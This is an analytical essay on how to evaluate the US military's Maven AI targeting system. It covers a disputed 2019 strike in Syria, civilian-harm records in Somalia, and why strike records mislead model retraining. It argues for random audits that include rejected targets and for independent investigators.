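In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book, reports that while most US surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home.

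The US military rejected Barakat's account. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public therefore can't use that review to confirm that the men were fighters, and their status remains disputed.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but nothing in the public account suggests that it identified the people inside. An evaluator who counted only detections would record a success, since human observers had missed the vehicle, but if Barakat is right, the same event led to the deaths of two civilians. A useful record would score the detection separately from the judgement that the vehicle was a threat, and would leave the second score open until someone had established who the men inside were.

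### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

In December 2017, Maven also reached an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. In an analysis for Airwars, a nonprofit that records civilian harm, Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm there. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

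The first claim is easier to support than any suggestion that AI caused the rise. Only months earlier, in March 2017, President Trump had signed a directive that let US Africa Command attack anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. During most of Barack Obama's presidency, the military could attack suspected members only if they posed a threat to the United States. The directive also required less coordination between agencies before a strike. Oladipo (2026) adds in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the new rules required less certainty about civilian casualties.

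The number of strikes also rose before Maven could have had much effect. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the year before. That year ended in January 2018, only weeks after Maven arrived. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* reports 48 strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four, about nine times as many per year.

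Dividing civilian deaths by the number of strikes would not isolate the AI's effect, because looser rules can also make each strike more dangerous to civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of ten strikes a year kill civilians under the old rules. Under the new rules there are 50 strikes a year, and without AI, 15 of them would kill civilians. If AI prevents civilian deaths in three of those 15, the other 12 still kill civilians. The number of strikes that kill civilians has risen sixfold, and their share of all strikes has risen from 20% to 24%, even though the AI reduced harm.

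Another difficulty is that the number of recorded deaths can rise when investigators start to pay more attention to a country, even if the actual number doesn't. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017. An Amnesty International investigation disputed this the following year, as Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reported.

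Even the number of strikes is uncertain. Airwars combines news reports, military statements, government documents and Somali social media. *Appendix A* (2023) used this data to count 329 likely US strikes against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which Africa Command had claimed only 245. A researcher who uses the official number will therefore get a higher rate of harm per strike than one who uses all 329.

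To separate the effect of AI, researchers would need a list of strikes in which Maven played a part. They could then compare those strikes with others from the same months, under the same rules, and investigate both groups in the same way. They would also have to account for the possibility that commanders used Maven in harder cases. The extent of Maven's use in strikes remains classified, so researchers can't make this comparison with public information. The Somali record is a reason to doubt confident claims that Maven made strikes safer, but it doesn't establish that Maven made them more dangerous.

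### How a model can learn from its own errors

Assessors mostly examine targets that were struck, and seldom those that the software or its users rejected. This selection leaves most of the targets the system missed out of the records. The records can also be wrong about the strikes they do cover. In April 2018 Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, anyone using the announcement as a reference label would have counted two civilian deaths as evidence that the target was correct.

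Suppose, in an invented example, that software examines 1,000 vehicles, 200 of which belong to enemy fighters. Commanders strike every vehicle it flags.

| | Enemy | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and struck | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Rejected | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 strikes, 120 hit the enemy and 80 hit civilian vehicles, so the software's precision is 60%. But assessors discover only 20 of the 80 mistakes and record the other 60 civilian vehicles as enemy ones. Their records therefore show 180 strikes on the enemy, for a precision of 90%.

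Suppose all 80 civilian vehicles were pickups carrying water tanks, and no enemy vehicle looked like that. The records list 60 of these 80 pickups, or 75%, as enemy vehicles, when the true figure is zero. A model retrained on the records will learn that a pickup with a water tank is probably hostile. If it flags more of them and assessors again discover only a quarter of the mistakes, the new records will also show 75%, and training on this additional data will make the model more confident in its error.

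The 80 enemy vehicles that the software rejected do not appear in the strike records. If developers assume that every rejected vehicle was civilian, the next model will also learn to reject vehicles like these.

### Checking a random share, including rejected cases

One remedy is to investigate a random share of all cases. In the example, auditors might establish the truth about 50 of the 200 struck vehicles and 100 of the 800 rejected ones. On average, they would find 30 enemy vehicles in the first sample and ten in the second. Each struck vehicle in the sample stands for four, and each rejected one for eight, so the estimated number of enemy vehicles is

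30 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 200.

The audit would show that the software had found only 120 of them, or 60%. The audit would also include about 20 of the pickups, all correctly labelled as civilian. Developers who retrain the model on these cases need to apply the same weights. Otherwise 40 of the 150 examples, or 27%, would be enemy vehicles, compared with 20% of all the vehicles the software examined.

Analysts can check a rejected target without attacking it. They can keep watching a building, look for later intelligence about it, or visit if troops take the area. A vehicle that drives away is harder to check. Auditors should record such cases as unknown, because the sample is no longer random if they drop them, and the records become too favourable if they count them as correct. NATO did something similar in Kosovo when it listed 60 claims as impossible to confirm.

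Unknown cases widen the range of possible answers. If auditors can't resolve ten of the 50 struck vehicles in a sample and find that 24 of the rest belonged to the enemy, the share of correct strikes in the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and a single figure would hide that uncertainty.

### Investigators outside the chain

Auditors who check a random sample can still repeat the original mistake, as those who audited Lavender may have done. Investigators who did not help choose the target are less likely to share the assumptions behind that choice and have less reason to defend the result.

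A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine made this kind of accusation about Kosovo. It claimed that commanders had suppressed the survey team's report on mobile targets because Clark did not want to tell NATO's political leaders that the damage had been overstated. Brigadier General John Corley, who led the assessment, said he knew of no suppressed study. Newsweek had obtained only a working draft, according to the magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. The accusation may be false, but it would have been easier to dismiss if the investigators had not reported to the command whose campaign they were assessing.

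Outside investigators also find evidence that a command may not collect. In November 2025 the United States carried out strikes around Jamaame in southern Somalia. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?") reports that the Guardian interviewed witnesses, examined photographs, video and X-rays of wounded children, and concluded that a strike had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. Africa Command's standard of proof requires that a US strike more likely than not caused the deaths. It reviewed the reports of civilian deaths and found that the evidence did not meet this standard. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that the command did not say whether it had interviewed victims or witnesses.

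A case that falls short of this standard should count as unresolved, not as a correct strike. How such cases are counted greatly affects the totals. Al Jazeera reports that the command has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars lists 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 dead. The true number could lie between the two, since the command leaves out deaths it considers unproven and Airwars' upper figure includes deaths that are only suspected.

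Outsiders can also misjudge a strike, because they rarely see the military's video or know exactly where each weapon landed. They may blame an air strike for deaths in a ground battle. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame between 16 and 18 November, but its figures cover both air strikes and ground fighting and don't identify who caused each death. Investigators with access to both the strike records and the witnesses could settle more cases than the military or outsiders can alone. Access has recently worsened in one respect, because Africa Command has paused the casualty estimates it used to give reporters, as Oladipo notes.
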